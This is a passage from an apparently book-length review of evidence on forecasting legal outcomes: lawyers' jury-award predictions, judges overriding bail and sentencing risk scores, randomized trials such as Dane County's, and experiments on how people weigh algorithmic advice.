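An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. In a large group of similar cases, the plaintiff would win $100,000 at trial, and the trial would cost each side $20,000. Each side's lawyer is independently and equally likely to predict an award of $70,000, $100,000 or $130,000, so the lawyers are right on average. The two sides can find a settlement that both prefer to a trial unless the plaintiff's estimate exceeds the defendant's by more than $40,000, their combined trial costs. That happens only when the plaintiff's lawyer predicts $130,000 and the defendant's lawyer predicts $70,000, which is one case in nine. Anyone who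 studied only the trials would find that every lawyer had been too optimistic by $30,000, although the lawyers' predictions across all the cases were unbiased.

Kiser and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to cases that settle. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues followed cases until they ended, whether or not they settled, so their finding that lawyers were overconfident is less affected by this problem.

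### A second opinion from a colleague

In *Predicting Civil Jury Verdicts* (2011), Jacobson, Dobbs-Marsh and colleagues asked lawyers to estimate jury awards in cases where they did not represent a client. Pairs of experienced plaintiffs' personal-injury attorneys, and pairs of law students, considered six real California lawsuits in which juries had awarded between $35,000 and $4.25 million. Each person first estimated the award alone, then saw their partner's estimate and could revise their own. The partners then agreed on a joint estimate, after which each gave another individual one.

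The attorneys were much more accurate than the students, but still far from precise. *A second opinion can be helpful … or not* (Mathie, 2016) illustrates the typical errors using a $100,000 award. An attorney working alone might estimate it at anywhere from $41,000 to $244,000, and a student at anywhere from $15,000 to $670,000. After the attorneys saw a partner's estimate, their range narrowed to between $48,000 and $210,000.

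They could have gained more by averaging the two estimates. On average, the attorneys moved only 20 percent of the way toward their partner's figure, while the students moved a third of the way. About 53 percent of the attorneys ignored their partner entirely, and only 5.5 percent averaged the two figures. Mathie reports that the attorneys were better than the students at telling good estimates from bad ones, but this did not make up for how little weight they gave their partners' estimates. When they had to agree on a joint figure, they did about as well as a simple average would have.

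Averaging two estimates helps most when one is too high and the other too low. If a jury awards $100,000 and two lawyers predict $60,000 and $150,000, they miss by $40,000 and $50,000, but their average misses by only $5,000. If they predict $60,000 and $80,000, they miss by $40,000 and $20,000, and their average misses by $30,000, which is no better than their typical individual miss. The attorneys' estimates were too low 63 percent of the time and the students' 87 percent. If errors were independent, about 47 percent of attorney pairs would have one estimate on each side of the award, compared with only 23 percent of student pairs. A partner from the same practice is likely to make the same mistakes, so a lawyer with a different background gives a more useful second opinion.

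Even so, the average of all the students' estimates was more accurate than the average attorney working alone. Six lawsuits are too few to establish the exact size of these gains, but we would expect a benefit from the arithmetic of averaging.

### Lawyers against software

In 2017 a British start-up called CaseCrunch ran a week-long contest between its software and more than 100 commercial lawyers. Both predicted whether the Financial Ombudsman Service had upheld complaints about mis-sold payment protection insurance. Legal IT Insider's *‘Machine beats man’ in CaseCrunch lawyer challenge* reports that the software was right on 86.6 percent of 23,291 complaints, and the lawyers on 62.3 percent of their 775 predictions.

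The contest is now mainly of historical interest, and it was weak evidence at the time. CaseCrunch, which devised it, had a product to sell, although two outside judges oversaw the event. The ombudsman had already decided the complaints, and the software was scored on every complaint in the data the company received, so it is unclear whether the software had learned from the same cases. The results included no baseline. A patent litigator who attended objected that the lawyers had no real experience of this kind of insurance, and a founder of the company conceded that this had been a concern. Artificial Lawyer's *AI Beats Human Lawyers in CaseCrunch Prediction Showdown + DATA UPDATES* (2017) includes the company's own caution that the result did not show machines to be better at predicting outcomes in general.

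Studies comparing people with newer models have often used forecasters who are still in training. In *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), as in the tribunal study by Watson and colleagues, the human forecasters were two PhD candidates in employment law. They predicted the outcomes of 1,371 cases and could mark a prediction as low confidence. To choose between a practising lawyer's forecast and a language model's, a client needs a test in which both predict the same pending cases.

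Bardash's *Law Firms Are Using AI as Strategy Tool* describes an early 2026 survey of AI and innovation leaders at 300 American law firms. Most considered AI tools at least somewhat reliable for forecasting, but lawyers more often used them to confirm a strategy or find holes in it than to calculate the odds. Listing weaknesses did not improve calibration among Goodman-Delahunty's lawyers, though a model may point out weaknesses that a lawyer had missed. Jacobson's attorneys did improve when they took account of another person's estimate. A firm might therefore get more from a model by asking it for a probability and recording that beside the lawyer's own.

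### Stake, feedback and skill

Lawyers can forecast badly because they want to win, because they never learn how accurate their past forecasts were, or because they cannot assess the case well enough. Each cause needs a different remedy.

Having a stake in the case probably explains much of the lawyers' overconfidence. But lawyers may be more likely to take claims they already believe in, so their confidence alone cannot prove this. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to one side of a simulated dispute. Participants still tended to overrate their own side, and Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues note that this bias strongly predicted failure to settle. Thinking about the weaknesses of their case helped these participants, perhaps because they had less invested in it than a lawyer with a real client.

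Jacobson's attorneys usually represented plaintiffs, but when they had no client in the case, they guessed too low more often than too high. If plaintiffs' lawyers were simply optimistic people, we would expect the opposite. Six lawsuits are too few to settle the matter, and their juries may have been unusually generous, but the results support asking a lawyer who is not working on the case.

Poor feedback would explain why experience didn't help. When the researchers called back and didn't remind the lawyers of their minimum goals, 66 percent said they had reached them, nine points more than actually had. Of the 208 who had fallen short, two thirds were pleased with the result. Lawyers also don't learn what the court would have done when a case settles, so trial practice often lacks the prompt, clear feedback that skilled intuition needs. Keeping a written record of forecasts, as Dawes recommended,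 would help and would also show a firm which lawyers' forecasts to trust.

The evidence for a lack of skill is more mixed. Attorneys estimated awards far better than students did, so they had clearly learned something about juries. But their estimates were typically off by a factor of about 2.5, even though they had no stake in the cases. The mostly academic experts of 2002 had no clients to please and still did worse than a simple rule. A second lawyer's independent estimate can cancel some of this error, but not the part that lawyers share. A model trained on past awards might correct that part too, if enough similar cases went to trial.

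## Court records of judges who overrule risk scores

The forecasts discussed so far predict what judges will decide, but many American judges also receive forecasts about defendants, called risk scores. A risk score is a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. Judges receive it when deciding whether to release the defendant before trial or what sentence to impose. They can overrule the score and often do, so court records contain thousands of overrides by experienced judges.

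### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that defendant would have committed misconduct, which here means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the records contain outcomes only for the people whom judges released. For example, if a judge sees 200 defendants and releases 100 of them, the records show whether misconduct occurred for only those 100.

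| Risk score | Released | Misconduct among those released | Jailed | Misconduct if the judge had released them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 8 | 20 | unknown |
| High | 20 | 6 | 80 | unknown |

Fourteen of the people this judge released went on to commit misconduct. An algorithm that also released 100 people would have picked the 100 with low scores. If the 20 low-scoring defendants in jail were like the 80 the judge released, two of them would have committed misconduct, and the algorithm's total would have been 10, better than the judge's 14. But the judge may have jailed those 20 for a good reason, such as a threat against a witness. If half of them would have committed misconduct, the algorithm's total would have been 18, and the judge chose better. The records are consistent with both possibilities.

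People who forecast Supreme Court decisions don't have this problem, since the Court rules whatever anyone has predicted.

### Using lenient judges to test an algorithm

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, got around the problem by using differences in how often judges release defendants. They studied bail decisions in New York City, where cases reach judges more or less by chance, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

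Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers know how the 90 defendants released by the lenient judge behaved. They can "jail" the ten that the algorithm rates riskiest, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 got into trouble, the algorithm was better than the strict judge at choosing whom to jail.

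This comparison can only evaluate jailing more people. To simulate an algorithm that makes every decision, the researchers also had to estimate how some of the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. In their simulations, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider, but violent crime fell too. The algorithm could also make these gains while reducing racial disparities.

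Kleinberg and colleagues then built a model that predicted from the case records whether a judge would release a defendant. Releasing people according to this model gave better results than the judges' actual decisions. Judges can see things that the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom. If this information had helped, the judges should have done better than the model. They did worse, so they were apparently responding to signals that did not predict risk. Goldberg's models of psychologists had likewise predicted more accurately than the psychologists.

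Researchers are still working on selective labels. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes new methods from Ben-Michael and colleagues that improve on current rules of thumb.

### How to tell whether an override helped

The New York judges had not seen the algorithm's predictions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 bail judges who could see a risk score. Their 2023 working paper has the same main results and describes the method in detail.

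The judges worked in a large mid-Atlantic city, and the study covers 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. A 6 for new arrests led to a recommendation to detain, and about 16 percent of cases received this recommendation. Judges usually decided from the report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. They overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall.

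A judge can override a score for two reasons. The judge may disagree with the algorithm about which defendants are risky, or may accept its ranking but want to release more people, or fewer. Only the first reason tests the judge's skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues isolate it by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

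Both rates are shares of the people released. For a judge who releases 90 percent of defendants, the comparison group is the 90 percent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking but uses a different cutoff gets a result of zero. A positive result means the judge ranked defendants less accurately than the algorithm.

The algorithm would release some people whom the judges jailed, so its misconduct rate has to be estimated. Some judges release nearly all the defendants who score below a given cutoff, so the misconduct rate among those they release is close to what it would be if the whole group were released. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's misconduct rate for the group against the share of the group that the judge released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. Repeating this for many cutoffs gave them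 the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that the misconduct rate would have been 14.7 percent if the judges had released everyone, lower than the 15.9 percent among the people they actually released. But releasing everyone would have raised the number of incidents from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free.

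These figures also imply that the jailed defendants, about 17 percent of the total, would have had a misconduct rate of about 9 percent if released, lower than the rate among the people the judges did release. But the 14.7 percent has a standard error of one point, which becomes about six points when we use it to work out the rate for this small group, so the jailed defendants could easily have been as risky as the others.

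### How the 62 judges did

On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of about six points. They estimate that 69 percent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, but the standard error there is about 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 40 percent to nearly all.

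The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. Their success seems to be more than luck, because judges' results in the first half of their cases helped predict those in the second. A judge whose estimated misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's in the first half was, on average, about 0.7 points above it in the second. A court that kept such records could learn something about whose overrides to trust, though most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to rank them reliably.

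The algorithm in use was a simple points system. When Angelova and colleagues compared the judges instead with a machine-learning model like the one Kleinberg's team had used, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95 percent.

### What set the better judges apart

Angelova and colleagues split the judges into two groups to find out what the better ones did differently. The first group contained the judges who were at least 90 percent likely to be worse than the algorithm, and the second contained all the others. The first group's misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's, and the second group's was 1.5 points below it.

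The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often. Years of experience, gender, race, political party, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. That result was barely statistically significant, and testing eight characteristics gives about a one in three chance of at least one false positive.

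Angelova and colleagues also modeled each group's decisions, using only facts that the algorithm had. The two models performed almost identically, both slightly worse than the algorithm, so the groups must have differed in how they used other information. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the other judges did worse than theirs. In the lens model's terms, the better judges had a positive C, meaning that they picked up predictive information that the formula missed.

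The reports contain some clues about what separated the better judges from the weaker ones. The weaker judges were less willing to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult, which does predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race when deciding bail, while the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail.

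The better judges also set different conditions for release. They were about ten percentage points less likely to require money bail, nine points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment or monitoring, and more likely to order supervision. If these conditions prevented misconduct, some of the judges' advantage came from managing defendants well rather than from predicting their behavior.

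Judges also reacted to news about other people's cases. After judges heard a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. The weaker judges' rate fell by 5.6 points, while the better judges' barely changed. Chance alone would produce a difference that large between the groups about 6 percent of the time, so the evidence for it is only suggestive. A lawyer who has just watched a model get a famous case wrong might similarly become too quick to override it in the next one.

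### Did the judges have other aims?

A judge who cares about more than misconduct may knowingly release someone with a high risk score, and counting that as a bad prediction would be wrong. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but some may have had other aims.

Judges might worry much more about violence than about missed court dates, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis for missed court dates alone, new arrests alone and arrests for violent crimes alone. The results were similar. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

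The evidence doesn't support another possible explanation, that judges deliberately favor some groups, such as the young. If they did, they should do about as well as the algorithm when the comparison covers only defendants of similar age. But in every subgroup the researchers tested, whether they divided defendants by age, race, education or the seriousness of the charge, at least 74 percent of judges did worse. These tests can't rule out every aim. A judge might favor defendants who have children or a steady job, for instance, though that would depart from the law.

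### Sentencing in Virginia

At sentencing, judges may legitimately consider punishment and rehabilitation as well as risk. Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) studies what happened when Virginia gave its judges a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offenses. Most of the detail below comes from the 2019 version of the study.

Virginia had abolished parole in the 1990s and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it aimed to keep the 25 percent of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk out of jail or prison. From July 2002, a worksheet for each eligible offender produced a score, and a low score led to a check in a box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". This usually meant probation, or a short jail term in place of prison. (By 2016, according to *Judging Risk*, 46 percent of eligible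 offenders scored as low risk.)

Judges departed from the recommendation in 56 percent of cases. Many sentences came out of plea deals, so some of these departures were the prosecutor's choice. The score still affected sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just below the cutoff with almost identical offenders just above it. Those just below were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

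Yet the total amount of incarceration did not change. Judges were more lenient when the box was checked, but they apparently took an empty box as a warning, which Virginia had not intended. Sentences fell by about 7 percent for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10 percent for the fifth with the highest, compared with what judges would have given without the score.

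Stevenson and Doleac found no reliable drop in reoffending, although using the score should have reduced crime if it put more of the riskiest people behind bars. In the 2019 version of their paper, the share of offenders with a new felony conviction within three years rose by about one percentage point. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

Age is a large part of the explanation. Being under 30 added 13 points to an offender's score, while having served five or more earlier terms in jail or prison added nine. Courts have traditionally treated young offenders leniently, considering them less responsible for their actions, and Virginia's judges continued to do so. After Virginia introduced the score, offenders under 23 became four percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older offenders. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the increase would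 have been 15 percentage points, and young offenders' sentences would have grown by 53 percent relative to those of older offenders.

A researcher who scored these judges only on reoffending would count their leniency toward young defendants as mistakes. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that bail researchers have done this too, and that studies like Kleinberg's overstate how badly judges predict. In Angelova and colleagues' study, most judges did worse than the algorithm even among defendants of similar age, which partly answers this concern.

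The published article adds that strict adherence to the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but led to longer sentences for young people. Whether the Virginia overrides were worthwhile therefore depends partly on how much we value leniency for the young, which accuracy scores don't measure.

The score's limits also matter. Stevenson and Doleac tried to build a better one, but it explained less than 3 percent of the variation in who reoffended. Both scores did sort many offenders by risk, however. They also found that incarceration reduced offending for up to seven years after sentencing, so prison did not cancel out the benefit of locking up the riskiest people by making them more likely to reoffend.

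### Scores as political cover

Judges may face public anger if they release someone who then commits a serious crime, but they seldom hear about it when they jail someone harmless. Several Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they felt this pressure. A low risk score gives judges a way to defend their decision if a release goes wrong.

Virginia designed its separate risk score for sex offenders only to permit longer sentences for high-risk offenders, and it gave judges no information on how likely anyone was to reoffend. Yet sentences for rape became about 24 percent shorter after the score was introduced. Judges seem to have treated the absence of a high-risk warning as a reason for leniency.

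Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a similar effect in bail decisions. Albright compared cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not, and found that a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that recommendations make mistakes less costly for the judge. (A randomized trial of risk scores has tested judges' responses more directly.)

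Public pressure can also make judges follow a score more closely without improving their results. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little.

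Judges may also worry about how using a score makes them look. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines how concerns about legitimacy affect judges' use of pretrial scores, and notes that relying on a score that misrepresents a defendant's risk can undermine trust in the judge. A judge's decision to follow or override a score may therefore be weak evidence of what the judge expects the defendant to do.

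### Arrests, convictions and racial bias

Arrests are a poor measure of crime. The police miss many offenses, and they sometimes arrest innocent people. If they patrol some neighborhoods more heavily, people who live there will look riskier than others who behave the same way. An algorithm trained on arrests can learn this pattern, and its predictions will then look accurate in a study that also uses arrests to measure crime.

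Arrest records depend partly on where the police patrol. The best response to this problem in the bail research is a separate test on missed court dates, which depend much less on patrols. The judges still generally did worse than the algorithm on that test.

Measuring reoffending by convictions instead of arrests requires stronger proof that someone committed a crime, but it misses crimes that never lead to a conviction. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* uses convictions despite this limitation. Among the nonviolent offenders in Virginia, 12 to 16 percent had a new felony conviction within three years, while 33 to 40 percent faced a new felony charge.

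A score can also carry past discrimination into new decisions without using race as an input. In Virginia, white offenders were 11 percentage points more likely to be classed as low risk than Black offenders whose crimes and records led to the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines. Earlier incarceration, employment, gender and marital status contributed most to the racial gap in scores. Unemployment and being single may help to predict reoffending, but a court would not normally punish someone for either.

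The gap in scores did not clearly widen the gap in sentences across the state, since judges had already been sentencing Black offenders more harshly. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase of up to 12 percent in Black offenders' sentences relative to white offenders'. Racial disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the score, partly because Black offenders had higher scores and partly because judges were more likely to make lenient exceptions for white offenders with high scores.

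Another study covered more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) reports that the recommendations markedly reduced jail time for low-risk offenders, but that judges still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. The reduction is compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's finding that harsher sentences for other offenders offset the leniency, leaving total incarceration unchanged.

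In the bail study, about a third of the judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm, measured as the difference in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same risk of misconduct. The judges who predicted misconduct better than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial gaps, so the less accurate judges were probably not trading accuracy for racial fairness. But the measure of risk includes new arrests, so if the police arrest non-white defendants more readily for the same behavior, this test will understate the unfairness of both the judges and the algorithm.

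## Experiments on people who receive a model's forecast

Court records show what judges decided with a risk score, but not what they would have decided without it. Researchers can estimate the difference by randomly choosing which cases come with a score. Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab did this with real defendants in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the experiment in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* as the first real-world randomized trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal cases.

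### The Dane County trial

Soon after an arrest in Dane County, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or to require cash bail, a deposit for leaving jail. The score in the trial, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to rate, from 1 to 6, the risk of missing court and the risk of committing a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violence. A formula then combines these ratings with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

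A court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival, and staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation only in even-numbered cases. In both groups, judges had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and often heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family and record. The trial therefore tested what the printout added to the usual information.

The first results cover 1,891 cases, about 40 percent of those in the trial.

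| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Total | | 943 | 948 |

Judges agreed with the recommendation in 70 percent of cases when they could not see it and in just under 76 percent when they could. The increase of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of two points, so it is probably real, but it is small. Judges who saw a recommendation for cash bail imposed it 52 percent of the time, but judges who had not seen the recommendation imposed it in 43 percent of the same kind of case, so the 52 percent figure overstates how much judges deferred. Some decisions moved toward cash bail and others away from it, so the overall share of people who had to pay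 hardly changed.

### Whether the score reduced mistakes

Judges can make two mistakes here. They can give a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or demand cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. Nobody can observe the second mistake in a single case. But because the two groups are alike, about the same share of each would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If judges who see the score correctly release more of these people, they must be demanding cash from fewer of them:

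change in needless cash bail = −(change in correct releases)

In the data that Imai and colleagues published, 52.4 percent of people whose judge lacked the score got a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 53.1 percent of those whose judge had it. Needless cash bail therefore fell by an estimated 0.7 points. Signature bonds followed by a new crime fell from 22.4 to 21.3 percent. Together, the two changes lower the error rate by 1.7 points, but that estimate has a standard error of nearly four points. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analyzed an updated version of the data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). After adjusting for differences between cases, they found no significant change in the error rate for new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates.

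They also estimated how the score would have done without a judge. Because a judge decided every case in the trial, the estimate is a range. The outcome is on record when the score recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, but when the score recommended a signature bond and the judge required cash, nobody knows how the person would have behaved otherwise. The two ends of the range come from assuming that these people would all have behaved well, and then that they would all have behaved badly.

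Even with this uncertainty, the score alone would have led to significantly more needless cash bail than the judges did, without clearly reducing releases followed by a crime. For new crimes, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that the judges are the better choice if a needless demand for cash is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. Below that ratio, the data do not show which is better.

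This result differs from that of the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, in which most judges did worse than an algorithm. That study compared the two at equal release rates, so a strict cutoff could not make the algorithm look worse. In the Dane County cases where judges did not see the formula's recommendations, the formula recommended cash bail in 36 percent and the judges imposed it in only 25 percent. A strict cutoff produces needless bail even if the score ranks people well. The trial is therefore good evidence that the county's recommendations were too harsh to follow automatically, but weaker evidence that judges are better at judging risk.

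Judges without the score may also have been too strict. Of the 943 people whose cases they decided, 264 committed a new crime. The judges had given 211 of these people signature bonds, and had demanded cash from 185 people who committed no new crime. If cash bail changed nobody's behavior, the judges made 396 mistakes, while giving everyone a signature bond would have resulted in 264. The judges did better than that only if cash bail prevented more than 66 people from committing a crime, or if we consider a new crime considerably worse than needless bail.

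Ben-Michael's team also gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3 was harsher than the judges and more often chose cash bail when it was unnecessary. This is little evidence about how a current model would do with the whole case file, because Llama 3 had only a short list of facts and no record of how often people in the county reoffend, and much stronger models have since replaced it.

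### The final results

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), which covers the full trial with two years of follow-up, reached similar conclusions. It found that judges moved modestly toward the recommendations, with a larger shift for some high-risk people. Among those who scored 5 for new crime, 45 percent got a signature bond when the judge saw the score, compared with 58 percent when the judge did not. But 28 percent of people whose judges saw the scores committed a new crime, compared with 27 percent of the others. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

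Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons. First, the score predicted missed court dates poorly. People with high scores missed court only somewhat more often than people with low scores. Second, bail had little effect on behavior. They estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. In the group of 943, that would be about 47 people, fewer than the 66 the judges needed to beat the rule of releasing everyone.

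If the second reason is right, even a perfect forecast could not have reduced crime much, because the decision it informed had little influence on crime. A client's choice between settling and going to trial, however, directly changes the result. Unchanged crime rates therefore don't show that forecasts are useless to people whose decisions affect the result.

The design may also have affected how closely judges followed the score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges as more likely to follow recommendations when they see them in a larger share of their cases. If that is right, a trial that provides scores in half of all cases will understate the effect of providing them in every case. According to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), Dane County began providing the score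 in every case in January 2020. The follow-up was still under way, and the final report, which found that the score made no difference to outcomes, came four years later.

The weak response in Dane County seems to be typical. *Man and Machine* (2026), a research review, concludes that AI tools have changed judges' bail and sentencing decisions only slightly, if at all.

### Lay people against a commercial risk score

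Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested how well people predict reoffending without a model's forecast, which gives a baseline for judging how well people use one. They recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. Participants were right 62 percent of the time on average, compared with about 65 percent for COMPAS, a commercial risk score that courts have used on more than a million offenders. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that pooling the participants' answers raised their accuracy to 67 percent, although they saw only seven facts about each defendant and COMPAS can use 137.

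The result was surprising because formulas had beaten experts in decades of studies. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) suspected that the task had been unusually easy for people. Dressel and Farid had told participants after every answer whether it was right, the descriptions contained only a few useful facts, and nearly half of the defendants had reoffended. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people, chose at random who received feedback, and added three datasets in which reoffending was less common. The table gives their results for the Florida defendants.

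| What people predicted | Share for whom it happened | People without feedback | People with feedback | COMPAS | Always predicting "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 62% | 64% | 65% | 52% |
| Arrest for a violent crime | 11% | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

For new arrests of any kind, people were nearly as accurate as COMPAS even without feedback. They did much worse on violent crime, predicting it far too often even though the instructions repeatedly stated how rare it was. Feedback removed most of this error, because people who were repeatedly told they had wrongly predicted an arrest became less willing to predict one. But COMPAS was no more accurate on violent crime than a rule that always predicts "no", so its lead over the participants there is mainly due to base rates.

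Ranking people by risk is a better test of insight. In another set of data, Lin and colleagues gave some participants ten more risk factors, such as employment and drug use. The half of the group that participants without feedback picked as riskier contained 58 percent of those who went on to reoffend, compared with 50 percent for a random half. The half picked by the risk tool contained 74 percent, and the half picked by a statistical model contained 80 percent. With only a few facts, people had ranked defendants about as well as the models. The extra facts did not make people's rankings worse, but only the models' rankings improved much.

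Feedback can correct a poor sense of base rates within 50 cases, which is encouraging for lawyers. The experts in the 2002 Supreme Court contest predicted "affirm" too often, and a running score might have corrected this. However, a long case file may help a model more than it helps a person.

### Why people both shun and favor algorithms

None of those participants saw a model's forecast. Two well-known sets of experiments tested how people respond when they do see one, and the results seem to conflict.

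Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business school students would do. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how accurate they were. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's later forecasts or on a person's. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. They seemed to forgive mistakes more easily in people than in the model.

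Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found the opposite tendency. Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. Some read that the second estimate came from an algorithm and others that it came from people, though the number was the same. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

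weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a lawyer estimates a 40 percent chance of reversal, sees a model's forecast of 70 percent and revises her estimate to 55 percent, she has given the forecast a weight of 0.5, because she moved halfway toward it. On average, people gave more weight to advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it.

Differences in design could explain the conflict. Dietvorst's participants had seen the model make mistakes and had to accept or reject it as a whole. Logg's participants usually knew nothing about the algorithm's record and could move part of the way toward its estimate. Logg's main comparison was also between an algorithm and other people, and participants' preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own judgment. National security professionals, who make forecasts for a living,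 gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. The attorneys who moved only a fifth of the way toward a colleague's estimate of a jury award were similarly attached to their own opinions.

Later experiments tested some of these explanations. Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who Is the Expert?*, produced both aversion to algorithms and appreciation of them by changing only how they described the person and the algorithm. People's attitudes to algorithms seem to vary with how competent the source appears, how much control they keep and what they have seen it get wrong.

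Lawyers at a firm might therefore give a model a good deal of weight when it arrives, then abandon it after it misses one famous case, as the 2002 model missed *Lawrence v. Texas*. Neither experiment's measure shows whether a given lawyer should move more or less toward the model's forecast. That depends on whether the lawyer or the model is more accurate, and on whether they make different mistakes.

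### When people and AI work together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, to test whether people working with AI do better than people or AI alone. Every experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

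| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks that involve making a decision | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that involve creating content | +0.19 |
| The same, when the person alone beats the AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI alone beats the person alone | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination's gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. Forecasting whether a court will affirm or reverse is a decision task.

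In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final choice after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to ignore the AI. They cite a study that used the same design for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent.

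We can work out what this implies about overrides if each task had two possible answers. If people override the AI in a share s of cases and are right in a share r of those, accuracy changes by

s × (2r − 1)

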